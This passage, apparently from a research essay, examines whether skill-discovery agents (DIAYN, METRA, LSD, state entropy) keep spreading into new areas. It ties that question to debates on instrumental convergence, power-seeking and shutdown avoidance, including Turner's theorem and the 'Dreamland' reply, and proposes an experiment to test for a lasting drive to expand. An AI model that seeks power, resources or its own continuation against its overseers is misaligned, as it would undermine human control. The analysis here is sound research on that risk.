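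Their own method gives the policy a description of each state that groups places by what actions do there. In the corridor, it would group cells 20 and 80 together, because stepping right has the same effect in both, and would keep cell 50 separate while the door is shut. The method also trains φ so that similar actions move it in similar directions. These skills reached 83.9% of goals in the new layouts but only 66.4% for new tasks in the old one. The new layouts may therefore have been easier, which would make HILP's drop more striking.

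Both changes were necessary. The new φ alone gave 25.1% and the new policy input alone gave 0%. In another test, the skills had no further training in the new maze, and a search program chose their labels from a sample of the maze's states. HILP's skills reached 1.2% of goals and the new skills reached 66.3%.

However, HILP transferred well when it learned from more varied recordings. With the benchmark's exploratory data for the large maze, HILP reached 93.3% of goals in new layouts, and the new method reached 51.7%. An agent can therefore learn skills that transfer either because a designer hides irrelevant features or because its experience is varied enough.

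State-entropy rewards may also carry over better than METRA's results suggest. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) rewards an agent at each step for being far from the states it visited earlier in the same episode. In the games Maze, Jumper and Miner, agents trained this way scored nearly as well on unseen levels as on their training levels. They also learned to avoid anything that ended the episode, because a longer episode earned more reward. DIAYN's constant term similarly encourages agents to keep the episode going.

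This is the strongest evidence here for the third premise. A policy that goes on covering unseen mazes has learned a general way of spreading rather than a single route. *Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate* (2020) had offered the intuition that an exploration policy might transfer more easily than a model of how one particular world works, and the game results give that some support.

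Designers want skills that work in new places, so they have good reason to hide location from the policy or to train in many layouts. Those changes would also make a habit of travelling outward transfer to new places. The failures of METRA's skills are therefore a poor reason to expect that later agents will stop travelling outward in a new place.

Habits can also carry over in unintended ways. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, discusses an agent that learned to open chests with keys. In environments with many keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. He argues that such examples depend on very simple systems, and that such errors shrink as systems become more capable and train in more varied environments.

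That reassurance is less helpful for the agents discussed here. Most of them are simple systems, and if the training reward itself favours spreading, more varied training should make them spread more reliably.

### What the reward can see

So far, expansion has meant moving over a larger area, because most of these experiments measure position. But a designer can give DIAYN's discriminator any function of the agent's observations as input, and with the CSD method of Park and colleagues, a robot arm learned to control an object as well as its own movements.

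The choice of distance matters as much as the choice of feature. The GenDa paper notes that rewards for temporal distance favour large movements, which hinders the small, precise movements needed to handle objects.

In principle, the feature could be the files a software agent can open, the accounts it controls, or its money. The following example is worked out from the formulas, not taken from an experiment. Suppose an agent starts with €100 and the reward depends only on its balance.

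| Reward | What earns the most |
|---|---|
| DIAYN with ten labels | Holding ten different balances, such as €95 to €104 |
| State entropy | Spending equal time at every balance it can reach, including zero |
| LSD, with labels +1 and −1 | Gaining as many euros as possible under one label and losing as many as possible under the other |
| METRA, with labels +1 and −1 | Reaching balances that are many steps apart |

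Only LSD gives reward in proportion to the amount of money. METRA's reward depends on how quickly money can move. If the agent can give everything away in one step, every balance is one step from zero, so φ can differ by at most 2 between any two balances. Earning €1,000 one euro at a time would then add almost no reward, for the same reason that the corridor's door adds almost none when a chute leads from cell 100 back to cell 1.

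LSD's agent also doesn't learn only to acquire money. With equal numbers of positive and negative labels, it spends half its training learning to lose it. The trained policy can gain or lose money, and whoever sets the label decides which. Judging a reward of this kind would require knowing what feature it measures, how it measures distance, and who or what chooses the label after training.

### Expansion as a means

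According to a different argument, agents would expand even without being rewarded for it, because power is a convergent instrumental goal, meaning that it helps with a wide range of final goals. An agent would then seek money, information or survival whatever it ultimately wanted.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) describes an agent's situation by the set of lotteries available to it, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. In his simplest definition of power, one situation gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some others. He then considers an agent that maximises expected utility, with goals drawn at random in a way that favours no outcome over any other.

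Such an agent is more likely than not to choose the situation with more power. Suppose the agent in the corridor wants to end up in one particular cell, and each of the 100 cells is equally likely to be the one it wants. Half the time, that cell is past the door, so the agent opens the door. The other half, if opening the door has no downside, the agent is indifferent and picks at random under Tarsney's rule for ties. Overall, it opens the door 75% of the time.

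The result is modest because real options are rarely so easy to compare. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and the agent has to choose between two kinds of power:

- It can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each.
- It can raise one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each.

An agent that finds three outcomes perfect and one worthless prefers the first, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that values only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it 1/2 instead of 1/3. Tarsney uses cases like this to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict which one a random agent will choose. He argues that the claim predicts more if an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning that it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. It predicts less in a world of many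 competing agents where seeking power has large downsides.

Thorstad is more sceptical. He separates three claims:

1. Power would help an agent achieve many different goals.
2. Many agents are likely to pursue power.
3. Many agents are likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Worries about catastrophe depend on the third, and he argues that the usual arguments establish much less. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it because he also cares about other things.

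He applies this to a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. According to the theorem, a choice that leaves more options open than another is at least as likely to be optimal under most ways of shuffling the rewards among states. Being shut down leaves almost no options, so most shufflings favour avoiding it.

Thorstad replies that we can infer little about what an agent will do with its own rewards from what it would do if they were shuffled. He also proposes replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. The theorem would then imply that most agents choose Dreamland, so either the danger has an easy fix or counting states is a bad way to predict what agents want.

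An agent trained on state entropy is rewarded for how many states it covers. Suppose 900 harmless states adjoin cell 1 of the corridor, and the agent can come and go freely. Opening the door now raises the maximum entropy from log 950 to log 1,000, a gain of 0.05 nats instead of the 0.69 it would gain without those states, so most of the incentive to open the door would be gone. The harmless states would have little effect on METRA's agent if they are all a step or two from cell 1.

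Tarsney and Thorstad therefore disagree about a different route to expansion. The agent in Tarsney's corridor opens the door to reach one cell and can then stop. A coverage reward has no target cell, and its designer chose it because it favours spreading, so there is less of the uncertainty about an agent's goals that is behind the dispute. But Tarsney's agent also plans, and considers what it could do in the space past the door. A finished skill may do neither, so evidence that power helps most planners wouldn't show that a skill trained to walk outward will look for new areas.

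### An experiment that would settle the matter

None of these transfer experiments gives a finished skill access to new territory and then lets it run without outside direction. In the maze and random-start tests, a search program or a controller with its own goal chooses the skill labels. The game results come closest, but each unseen level was new from the start, so they don't show whether an agent leaves familiar ground when it can.

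A direct test could go like this:

1. Build a set of rooms with a locked door, and train separate agents there with DIAYN, state entropy and METRA. Train a comparison agent to walk to random goals in the same rooms, so that it moves equally well but has no reward for spreading.
2. Train half of each group in one layout and half in a hundred layouts. Within each half, let some policies see their position and hide it from the others.
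3. Freeze the networks, remove the reward and open the door. Run every skill with no controller, and record how often it goes through, how soon, and how much of the new space it covers.
4. Repeat the test with the door in a side wall, away from the paths the skills usually take.
5. Give copies of each agent a task that they can complete entirely in the old rooms, with a small penalty for using the door. After equal training, count how often each agent still goes through.

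Each condition would need at least ten training runs, because skills can differ a lot from one run to the next.

If agents trained to spread go through the door no more often than the comparison agent, the third premise is false for that reward. If they go through only when the door lies on their usual path, they have a habit of moving in one direction, which could still be dangerous near a ditch but isn't a search for more room. They would show evidence of a lasting drive to expand if they found the side door more often than the comparison agent and kept using it in step 5, when doing so doesn't help with the task and incurs the penalty.

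The results so far suggest that DIAYN's skills would mostly stay where they are. METRA's should go through a door on their path, but travel far beyond it only if the policy can't see its position or has trained in many layouts. Agents trained on state entropy in many layouts seem the most likely to find the side door, especially if they can remember where they have already been. No experiment described above has tested step 5, and its result is hard to predict because even a little training on a task might erase the habit.
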